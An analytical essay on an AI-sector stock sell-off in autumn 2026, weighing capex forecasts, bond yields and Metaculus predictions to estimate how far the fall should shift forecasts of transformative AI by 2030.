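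Before the sell-off, the Metaculus forecast had been moving to earlier dates. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked the site's users when developers would announce the first general AI system. In late October 2025, their median answer was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By mid-March 2026, the median was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Both forecasts predate the sell-off, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

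Market watchers disagreed about what the fall meant. The analyst Dan Ives called it a panic and blamed the elections, Huang's resignation and the Federal Reserve. He thought selling was a mistake. The Associated Press described a deeper worry that AI might never produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres. That worry is a reasonable ground for doubting the investment, but not necessarily for doubting the technology.

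In *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*, posted on 21 November, the LessWrong user Pretentious Penguin (2026) wrote that the market had fallen at the same time as extraordinary news about AI and mathematics. The user wondered whether superintelligence might be one to five years away if investment continued, but investors were unwilling to pay for the necessary computing power. Whether their skepticism would delay superintelligence depends on whether companies cut their spending.

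### Spending plans and long-term yields

Spending plans were still growing when the sell-off began. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reported a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital expenditure by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies would reach $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. TrendForce had just raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

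ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) traced Microsoft's $5 billion reduction to delays at neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The fall in share prices did not cause the reduction.

By early December, Bloomberg Intelligence had cut its forecast of the neoclouds' capital expenditure for 2027 to 2030 by 40%, from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It lowered its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%. The reasons included worse financing conditions, a shortage of infrastructure and growing concern about data-centre construction.

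The neoclouds' reduction is about $129 billion a year, or 9% of what TrendForce expected the nine large companies to spend in 2027. If computing power were otherwise tripling every year, 9% fewer new chips would leave developers about three weeks behind. The delay would be longer if the hyperscalers made similar cuts, or if AI developers that rent from neoclouds could not find computing power elsewhere.

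Bond yields gave little sign that investors had changed their minds about AGI. Chow and colleagues' model predicts that real yields fall when investors lose confidence in transformative AI. The reported yields are nominal, but if expected inflation over ten years stayed about the same, the ten-year real yield rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points between 4 November and 4 December. Rising policy rates and the inflation caused by the war with Iran could have hidden the predicted fall. Good news about AI may also lower yields, so even a clear movement would have been hard to interpret.

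### How far the sell-off should move a forecast

The causes with the most support are tighter credit, expectations of less construction, nervousness about risk and Nvidia's own troubles. None of them is evidence that AI is less capable. It is still possible that AI progress had stalled and only insiders and some investors knew.

The table starts from the worked example with a 40% forecast of transformative AI by 2030, in which about a quarter of all crashes came from capability stalls. The evidence from the autumn makes a stall less likely, since Nvidia's revenue doubled, chips remained scarce and models improved quickly at two leading developers. The table treats the sell-off as if it had been a full crash and shows how the result depends on the weight given to this evidence.

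| How many times more probable the autumn evidence is without a stall | Chance that a stall caused the fall | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.84 | 36% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.88 | 37% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.91 | 38% |

The sell-off was smaller than an AI market crash, and smaller falls happen more often for ordinary reasons, so the likelihood ratio should be somewhat closer to 1. As evidence, the sell-off could reasonably lower a 40% forecast by one to four percentage points, to between 36% and 39%, with about two points as a fair single estimate. Someone who started at 70% should end between 66% and 69%.

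This reduction comes from the share prices alone. The evidence about AI progress helps explain the fall, but it also changes the forecast directly. If METR's findings and the mathematical proofs raised someone's estimate from 40% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 0.88 for the fall in share prices would then lower it to about 47%. Their timeline would still be shorter than it was at the start of the autumn.

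The estimate should fall further if chip rents drop because customers don't want the computing power, or if new models disappoint at several developers. OpenAI's missed targets would matter more if its customers were giving work back to people instead of moving to a competitor. If Nvidia were found to have overstated its sales, that would remove part of the evidence against a stall, and anyone who used the bottom row of the table might then need to use the top one.

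The update should shrink towards zero if credit eases and AI shares recover while usage keeps growing. It should also shrink if Nvidia files accounts that confirm its revenue. On 4 December, prices were still moving, the late filing was unresolved, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again the following week.
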